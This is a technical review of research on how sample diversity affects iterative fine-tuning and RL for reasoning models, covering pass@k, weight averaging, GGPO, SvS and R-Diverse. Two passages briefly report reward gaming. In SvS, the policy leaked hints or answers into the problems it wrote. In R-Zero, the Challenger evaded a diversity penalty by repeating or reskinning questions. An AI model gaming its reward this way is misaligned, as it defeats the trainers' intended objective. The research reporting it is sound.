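Suppose fine-tuning lowers a model's mean error rate across problems from 0.30 to 0.25 but raises the variance from 0.05 to 0.15, because the model now solves some problems nearly always and others almost never. Pass@1 rises from 70% to 75%, while pass@2 falls from 86% to 79%. Raising the sampling temperature lowers the variance but raises the mean error rate.

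Their remedy is to average the weights of the latest model with those of an early checkpoint, saved after the first epoch:

w = ½ w_early + ½ w_latest

The averaged model almost completely recovered the lost pass@k and also had a higher pass@1 than the latest model. The procedure requires a saved copy of the early weights but no extra samples. It resembles STaR's practice of restarting from the original model, but keeps part of what later training added.

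Dang and colleagues also continued training with GRPO from the averaged model, the last checkpoint and an early checkpoint. The averaged model reached a higher pass@1 with less data than either of the others. This supports the idea that lost diversity slows later learning, but diversity was not the only cause of the advantage, because averaging had also improved single-attempt accuracy before this training.

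The effect was milder in their largest test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they fine-tuned on 114,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Improvement in pass@16 and pass@32 slowed but didn't reverse, while pass@1 kept growing steadily. The fine-tuning data in all these experiments came from other models, and only one stage of reinforcement learning followed. The experiments don't test averaging after every round of RFT, though it would be easy to try.

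### Strozzi's two rounds with an exact verifier

Strozzi's June 2026 preprint gives clearer evidence about a plain loop, because each round uses new problems and every answer can be definitively marked right or wrong. Each task gives examples of text before and after a transformation, such as reformatting a name or a date, and asks for a program that performs it. A generator makes each task by picking a random program and running it on sample inputs, so new tasks take almost no effort to produce, and an exact interpreter checks every attempt.

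The model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen compressed to 4 bits, was given two examples per task and had to write a program that also worked on hidden examples. After each round, Strozzi trained the next version only on that round's successful programs. The base model in these comparisons had already been fine-tuned to learn the task format. Strozzi used no larger model at any stage.

The test sets had 200 tasks each. Programs in the easy set combined up to three operations, as in training, and those in the hard set combined up to four. The gains in the table are averages over four training runs, while the scores come from one of those runs.

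| Measure | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in pass@8, round 1 | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Gain in pass@8, round 2 | 1.9 points | 2.8 points |
| Pass@8, base model → after round 2 | 46.0% → 53.0% | 38.0% → 46.0% |
| Pass@64, base model → after round 2 | 68.0% → 61.5% | 57.5% → 52.5% |

The average gain was smaller in the second round on both easy and hard tasks. On easy tasks, the second-round gain may be zero, since one of the four runs got worse and the standard error of the average is about 1.4 points. On hard tasks, all four runs improved again.

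With 64 attempts, the base model still solved more tasks than the trained model in all four runs, by 6 to 13 tasks on the easy set and 7 to 15 on the hard set. Going from 8 to 64 attempts raised the base model's score on easy tasks by 22 points and the trained model's by only 8.5. The four results are not fully independent, because each compares a trained model with the same base model, and Strozzi measured pass@64 with only one split of the examples.

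The average number of distinct successful programs per solved training task rose from 2.79 to 4.05. This may be simply because the model succeeded more often, since each success can add at most one distinct program.

Strozzi attributes the slowdown to the model having less left to gain. If that were the only cause, each round would have closed about the same share of the remaining gap to the model's ceiling, for which the base model's pass@64 is a rough estimate. On easy tasks, the first round closed 33% of the gap between the base model's pass@8 and that ceiling, and the second closed 13% of what was left. On hard tasks, the shares were 26% and 19%. Something else probably slowed the loop as well, at least on the easy tasks.

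The study shows that fresh problems, a perfect verifier and a growing variety of collected solutions weren't enough to preserve pass@64 in this loop. No version used a diversity scheme, so the study can't show whether one would have helped. Two rounds are also too few to establish a plateau, particularly on the hard tasks, where the model was still improving. The evidence comes from one author, one small model and one artificial programming language, and Strozzi considers four training runs too few for a reliable confidence interval. Training each round only on new data may also have caused more narrowing than would occur in a loop that keeps old solutions.

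### Three reasons a loop stops improving

A plateau looks the same on a pass@1 curve whatever causes it, but each cause needs a different response.

| Cause | What the trainer would see | What should restart improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Lost diversity | Pass@k at large k falls below that of an earlier round | Solutions from earlier rounds, averaged weights or a diversity scheme |
| Exhausted problems | The model solves most training problems almost every time, and pass@k at large k holds steady | New problems that it solves only sometimes |
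| Limit of the base model | The base model also fails the remaining problems, even with very many attempts | Hints, a stronger model or training that reaches new solutions |

Several of these causes can operate at once. As a model masters its training problems, repeated training on the same solutions can make its outputs less diverse. It then stops solving some hard problems that the base model still solves occasionally, and these failures look like a limit of the base model.

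DIVE's results suggest that lost diversity wasn't the main cause of its plateau, since restoring diversity barely changed accuracy. The base model's limit doesn't explain the plateau well either, because on MATH the models solved about 60% of problems within 50 attempts but only about 19% on the first, which left much room to improve. On GSM8K, a shortage of usable problems is a plausible cause, because DPO needs both a correct and a wrong response to each problem, and wrong responses became scarcer as the model improved. A shortage is less plausible on MATH, where the model still failed about four times in five. The training method may have been the limit there, as it partly was for Mistral in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

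Exhausted problems can't be the cause in Strozzi's loop, because each round had new tasks. The fall in pass@64 suggests lost diversity, but there was also a sign of a harder limit. With 64 attempts, the base model found a program that fitted the two visible examples on 79.0% of easy tasks, but one that also fitted the hidden examples on only 68.0%. Strozzi describes this 11-point gap as out of reach of any amount of selection or self-training on this model, which is too strong because two examples often leave the intended program in doubt. When the model saw five examples instead of two, its pass@8 on easy tasks rose from 46.0% to 52.5%. Missing information therefore explains some of the apparent limit, and more than 64 attempts might have removed more of it.

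A trainer can separate the causes by splitting a stalled loop into branches. All branches start from the same model and get the same sampling and training budget for the next few rounds:

- One continues unchanged.
- One applies the diversity scheme to the same problems.
- One replaces the problems with new ones of similar difficulty for the current model.
- One adds a stronger model's solutions to the problems that the base model never solved.

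If only the diversity branch improves on the unchanged one, lost diversity was probably what limited further gains. If new problems help more, the trainer should spend the budget on finding them. The branch that adds a stronger model's solutions is the hardest to interpret, because those solutions also introduce new approaches to problems the base model could already solve. Using them only for problems that the base model failed to solve in several hundred attempts reduces this overlap.

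## Whether diversity schemes prolong gains in reinforcement learning

Repeated fine-tuning has distinct rounds, but in reinforcement learning the policy changes after every batch, and a run can last for thousands of updates. A diversity scheme is useful here if it delays the plateau that a run without it would reach, but new problems and extra computation can also delay that plateau.

### The dispute over long training

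Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that base models overtook their RLVR versions at large k. They concluded that RLVR only makes existing solutions more frequent. If so, training should stop helping once those solutions are reliable.

In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that a model trained for a long time on varied tasks solved problems that the base model never solved. They used a KL penalty to keep the policy close to a reference copy of itself, and periodically replaced that copy with the current policy. A fixed reference increasingly restricts the policy as it improves, and replacing the reference removes that restriction.

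Both findings can be true. Suppose training lets a model solve five problems that the base model never solves, but makes it stop solving eight that the base model rarely solves. The base model then solves more problems at large k, even though the trained model can solve some that the base model can't. In Yang's tests, the ProRL model similarly became far better at one AIME problem but stopped solving another.

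With more attempts, the base model might also solve some of the problems it "never" solved. ProRL combined longer training, varied tasks, a KL penalty and resets, so its main result doesn't show which of them mattered. None of the four directly rewards different solutions to the same problem.

### Agents that can search

The dispute began with mathematics, where the model works without tools. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (April 2026) examines whether the answer changes when a model can use a search tool. Its measure, PASS@(k,T), is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T searches. Raising T can help even when adding more attempts doesn't. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent first has to look up the director's name, so one search is usually not enough.

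The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 200 training questions. One copy of the model trained on them with GRPO for 1,000 steps, and another learned by imitating one expert search per question. Each copy then made 64 attempts at 100 test questions of each kind. "Bridge" questions need two searches in sequence, as in the film example, while "comparison" questions need two independent ones. The mathematics problems were a control, since neither copy had trained on mathematics.

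| Test questions | Base model solved | GRPO solved | Gained by GRPO | Lost by GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

The evidence is weak for the paper's conclusion that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do on tasks that require chained searches. On bridge questions, which require chaining, five questions were gained and one was lost. If training had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur 22% of the time. Pooling bridge and comparison questions gives ten gained and two lost, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. Some gain from training is therefore likely, but it was just as large on comparison questions, which need no chaining.

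The results at other search limits are also evidence against the chaining explanation. The table shows the share of bridge questions solved within 64 attempts.

| Searches allowed | Base model | GRPO | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 9% | 20% |
| 1 | 67% | 71% | 54% |
| 2 | 76% | 80% | 72% |
| 5 | 77% | 81% | 73% |

GRPO already led the base model by 6 points with no searches and by 4 points with one. The paper's analysis suggests that training mostly improved how the agent used retrieved text, by favouring strategies the base model already had. This is closer to Yue and colleagues' account than the word "expansion" implies.

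The contrast with imitation is stronger. GRPO solved nine bridge questions that the imitation model missed, and missed only one that the imitation model solved. Imitation also reduced the variety of searches. In 64 attempts at a question, the base model averaged 40 different query sequences, the GRPO model 46 and the imitation model 15. The paper attributes the difference to the learning signal, since both copies trained on the same questions. But GRPO also used far more computation, about 55 hours on one GPU compared with 12 minutes, and trained on its own attempts, while the imitation model trained on only one example per question.

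The study also tested a simple diversity scheme, a bonus of 0.1 for retrieving a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. With the bonus, the model gained four bridge questions and lost three, for a total of 78. A GPU memory conflict ended this run at about step 700, so it can't be compared fairly with the main run, which also stood at 78 at step 850. Plain GRPO had preserved the variety of searches without a bonus, so the scheme may have had little to add.

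### Eight thousand updates on the same problems

A longer test comes from Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*. They designed their method, GGPO, for training on responses from a slightly outdated version of the policy, but it also affects diversity because it treats correct responses to the same problem differently. It first adjusts each reward for how much the response's probability has changed:

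R_i = r_i − β log(π(y_i) / π_ref(y_i))

Here r_i is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, π is the current policy, π_ref is a saved reference copy, and β is 0.01. A softmax of R_i/β over the group gives each response a weight q_i, and the update reinforces that response in proportion to q_i − 1/G, where G is the group size.

Suppose two of eight responses are correct, and one of those two has become twice as likely since the trainer saved the reference while the other hasn't changed. Their weights are 1/3 and 2/3 respectively, so the update reinforces them by 0.21 and 0.54. Each wrong response gets −0.125. GRPO would reinforce both correct responses equally.

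This counters the tendency of an already likely solution to become even more likely relative to other correct ones. At GGPO's optimum, the probability of every correct response to a problem has risen by the same factor over the reference, as it would under exact filtering. In the handshake example, the odds of the halved product to the running sum would stay at six to one. GGPO therefore keeps a rare approach from becoming rarer relative to the most common one, but it doesn't make the rare approach relatively more common, as the unlikeliness reward does. It also can't undo any narrowing already present in the reference.

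Zhang and Zhang trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 8,000 updates on about 73,000 mathematics problems. They compared GGPO with GRPO and AGRO, an earlier method that uses the same adjusted reward in a different loss. The table gives average pass@k over 1,506 problems from five benchmarks, with one training run per method.

| Attempts | Base model | GRPO | AGRO | GGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.2% | 42.6% | 45.1% | 46.6% |
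| 4 | 38.6% | 56.1% | 57.4% | 60.9% |
| 8 | 47.4% | 61.4% | 62.0% | 66.2% |
| 16 | 55.4% | 65.7% | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| 32 | 62.7% | 69.4% | 69.2% | 73.9% |

GGPO improved more slowly than both other methods at first on MATH-500 but later overtook them, and its pass@32 was still rising late in the run. A scheme that prolongs gains should produce this pattern. New problems can't explain it, because all three methods drew on the same set. Extra computation probably doesn't explain it either, since the methods made the same number of updates and GGPO generated the fewest responses in total. Over three runs, average pass@1 was 46.6% for GGPO and 42.6% for GRPO, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points for each.

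Only part of that lead comes from treating correct responses differently. When Zhang and Zhang removed the adjustment for changes in probability, pass@1 fell to 45.1%, so the adjustment accounts for about 1.5 of the 3.9 points. They measured only pass@1 in this test, so we don't know how much the adjustment contributes at pass@32, where a diversity scheme should matter most.

The method depends heavily on renewing the reference. Replacing the reference every 160 updates gave a Pass@1 of 46.6%, replacing it every 320 updates gave 45.0%, and keeping it fixed gave 33.0%. GRPO scored between 42.4% and 42.6% under all three schedules. Resets like those in ProRL therefore don't prolong gains in every algorithm. ProRL's tasks were more varied, though, so resets may still have helped there.

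Even with a better objective, sustaining the gains also required sampling new responses during training. In a separate test, all methods trained on a fixed pool of responses from the base model. GGPO's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 33.0% to 59.8% after 240 updates, then fell to 48.3% by update 400.

The pass@k results do not settle the dispute with Yue and colleagues. All the trained models stayed ahead of the base model, but GRPO's lead shrank from 23 points at one attempt to 7 points at 32 attempts. The test could have missed the base model overtaking at higher k, because it stopped at 32 attempts and cut responses off at 2,048 tokens.

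### Varying the problems

The schemes described so far preserve different solutions to the same problem. A trainer can also vary the problems. New problems can replace those that the policy always solves, which give GRPO no signal. They can also reward an approach that wasn't needed for the old ones. For example, training on the handshake problem with a limit of three handshakes per arriving guest would reinforce the running sum without a diversity bonus.

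New problems need reliable answers, which are expensive to obtain. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@1*, avoid this cost by having the policy rewrite problems whose answers they already know. Their method, SvS, adds these steps to ordinary RLVR:

1. The policy attempts each original problem several times. The trainer picks out those it solves, but not often.
2. For each correct solution to one of these problems, the policy reads its own solution and writes several new problems that should have the same answer.
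3. The policy attempts each new problem several times, and the trainer marks the responses against the original answer.
4. A new problem earns a reward if the policy solves it at a moderate rate.
5. GRPO updates the policy on all three tasks: solving the original problems, writing new ones and solving those.

For example, given the solution 10 × 9 / 2 = 45, the policy might write a problem about ten chess players who each play every other player once.

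Requiring a moderate rate in step 4 keeps the policy from putting strong hints, or even the answer, into the new problem, as it learned to do when any correct response earned the reward. The rule doesn't guarantee that the problem is sound, however. If the policy writes that every pair of chess players meets twice, the right answer is 90, but the trainer still rewards responses that give 45. The faulty problem passes if the policy answers 45 at a moderate rate.

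SvS also adds less variety than freely written problems would. Each new problem is meant to keep the meaning and answer of the original, so the same approach usually works on both. For example, the halved product solves the chess problem as well as the handshake problem.

Even so, rewording problems seems to slow the loss of diversity. In a preliminary experiment, Liang and colleagues added 36,000 rephrased problems to 12,000 from MATH, and entropy fell more slowly. When they replaced the rephrased problems with similar ones at step 300, entropy began to rise. With SvS, which renews its problems continuously, entropy stayed roughly level.

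### Where the gain from SvS comes from

*Beyond Pass@1* (ICLR 2026) reports its main result for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct trained on about 17,000 problems. Pass@32 on AIME 2024 was 70.8% with SvS and 52.5% with plain RLVR. On AIME 2025 it was 65.2% with SvS and 42.4% with plain RLVR. Each exam has 30 problems, so the gains of 18.3 and 22.8 points amount to about five and seven problems. Plain RLVR levelled off after roughly 450 steps, while SvS kept improving.

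Liang and colleagues ran three other experiments to check the cause. The first continued plain RLVR until the policy had seen as many problem-solution pairs as with SvS. The second used the extra samples for more attempts at the same hard problems. The third generated new versions of easier problems, which the policy already solved 37.5% to 75% of the time.

The checkpoints were chosen by their AIME scores, so those scores are partly a result of selection. The table therefore shows the average for the two AIME exams separately from that for the four other competition benchmarks. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@32.

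| Training | AIME 2024 and 2025 | Four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RLVR | 29.4% / 47.5% | 19.1% / 43.1% |
| Plain RLVR, longer | 31.5% / 52.5% | 21.2% / 43.2% |
| More attempts at hard problems | 27.8% / 59.4% | 18.7% / 46.7% |
| New versions of easier problems | 29.5% / 49.4% | 19.4% / 39.5% |
| SvS | 39.9% / 68.0% | 22.0% / 45.6% |

Much of the gain in pass@32 comes from extra computation on hard problems. Making more attempts at the same problems produced over half of the improvement on AIME and slightly outperformed SvS on the other benchmarks. Outside AIME, longer plain training also produced most of the gain in pass@1.

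But on AIME, SvS improved both pass@1 and pass@32 more than either use of extra computation did, and its pass@1 was more than 8 points above the best alternative. The new problems therefore seem to have helped independently of the extra computation, though the selection of checkpoints makes the size of this effect uncertain. Outside AIME, new versions of easier problems gave a lower pass@32 than plain RLVR, so difficulty also mattered.

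The advantage was broader when the same model trained on 12,000 MATH problems. Average pass@32 over the six benchmarks was 54.6% with SvS and 38.6% with plain RLVR, and SvS scored higher on all six. Liang and colleagues ran their checks only on the other training set, so extra computation may account for some of this difference too.

SvS made the problems more varied but not their answers, which caused a separate weakness. Every answer in the set of 17,000 problems is a whole number, and the rewritten problems keep those answers. Adding thousands of them lowered accuracy on MATH-500, which also has other kinds of answer, from 87.0% with plain RLVR to 75.6% with SvS. Adding 8,000 problems with more varied answers raised the SvS result to 88.6%.

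Liang and colleagues also compared both trained models with the starting model at up to 1,024 attempts. On the AIME exams, plain RLVR and SvS both stayed ahead throughout, although guessing can produce correct answers with that many attempts. On MATH-500, the starting model overtook plain RLVR when given many attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but it did not overtake SvS.

### Self-play questions that only look varied

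SvS starts from problems with known answers. In self-play, by contrast, one copy of a model, the Challenger, writes questions from scratch, and another, the Solver, learns to answer them. Training alternates between the two, and one cycle is an iteration.

R-Zero, a self-play method from 2025, treats the Solver's most common answer to a question as correct instead of using a verifier. If s is the share of responses that give that answer, the Challenger's reward is min(s, 1 − s), which is highest when s is one half. To encourage variety, R-Zero penalizes questions that share wording with others in the same batch.

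Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Diverse* that the Challenger can avoid this penalty in two ways. It can repeat questions from earlier iterations, because the penalty covers only the current batch. It can also change a question's story but keep the reasoning, for example by turning a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels. In R-Zero, the repetition penalty fell over the iterations, while the share of new questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71% to 84%.

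R-Diverse changes how the loop measures and remembers questions:

1. A separate 7-billion-parameter coding model turns each question into a short Python program that solves it, with generic names in place of apples or chickens.
2. An encoder turns the program into a vector, so that questions with similar calculations get similar vectors.
3. The Challenger pays a penalty for similarity to other questions in the batch and to all those in a memory of earlier iterations.
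4. The trainer adds a question to the memory if between 30% and 80% of the Solver's responses agree on an answer.
5. The Solver trains on the new questions together with old ones from the memory, which make up 30% of its training set.

The memory penalty is

½ × max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ × max(0, average similarity − 0.25)

A question with a similarity of 0.9 to its closest match and 0.35 to the memory as a whole receives a penalty of 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. Since the reward for difficulty is at most 0.5, this removes at least half of it. The first term discourages near-copies, and the second discourages questions from areas the Challenger has already covered heavily.

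These similarities are measured between problems, not solutions. Each question has only one program, even if it can be solved in several ways, and the Solver gets no extra reward for using a rare approach, so any effect on the variety of solutions is indirect.

The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks for two Qwen3 base models.

| Model and method | Start | After 3 iterations | After 5 iterations |
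|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, R-Zero | 42.6% | 49.1% | 42.9% |
| 4 billion, R-Diverse | 42.6% | 50.7% | 52.6% |
| 8 billion, R-Zero | 49.2% | 54.7% | 53.1% |
| 8 billion, R-Diverse | 49.2% | 55.4% | 56.5% |

After three iterations, R-Diverse led R-Zero by only 1.6 points on one model and 0.7 on the other. Most of its advantage came later, when R-Zero got worse. Li and colleagues report that R-Diverse's accuracy rose in every iteration for both models.

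They also tested the 4-billion-parameter Solver on 200 questions from each iteration, grading it against GPT-4o's answers. The table shows the share it answered correctly before and after that iteration's training, and at the end of the whole run.

| Questions from iteration | Before that iteration | After it | After iteration 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 55.0% | 60.5% |
| 2 | 50.5% | 54.0% | 55.0% |
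| 3 | 49.5% | 51.5% | 56.5% |
| 4 | 48.0% | 51.5% | 51.0% |
| 5 | 47.0% | 50.5% | 50.5% |

The gain on each iteration's own questions fell from 7.5 points to between 2 and 3.5. With 200 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any one row. The questions also became harder. The Solver from iteration 1 answered 55% of the first set correctly but only 41% of the fifth.

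R-Diverse is the clearest case here in which greater variety among problems prolonged the gains. R-Zero also writes new questions in every iteration, but it got worse with more iterations, so neither new problems alone nor more iterations can explain the difference between the two. R-Diverse does need extra computation for its coding model and encoder, but these affect training only through the measure of similarity.

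Removing any one part lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 1 to 3 points, which supports this conclusion. Accuracy was 49.6% without the memory, 50.5% without the program-based measure, and 51.2% with the memory penalty but no old questions in training. Replaying old questions could help by preventing forgetting rather than by adding variety.

The result may not carry over to training with a verifier. In self-play, repeated questions could reinforce the same wrong majority answers, a danger that a reliable verifier would remove. The run was also short, at 15 Solver steps per iteration and 75 in total. GPT-4o still judged 53% of the Challenger's later questions equivalent to earlier ones, down from 59%. The late gains were not uniform. Between iterations 3 and 5, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 6.3% to 11.0% for the smaller model but fell from 17.7% to 12.2% for the larger.

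### Evidence at larger scale

The largest model in these experiments had 32 billion parameters, and only SvS was tested at that size. The tool-use study used one model with 7 billion parameters, GGPO was tested on models with 1.7 and 4 billion, and R-Diverse was tested on models with 4 and 8 billion. These results can't establish whether diversity schemes prolong gains from reinforcement learning in much larger models.
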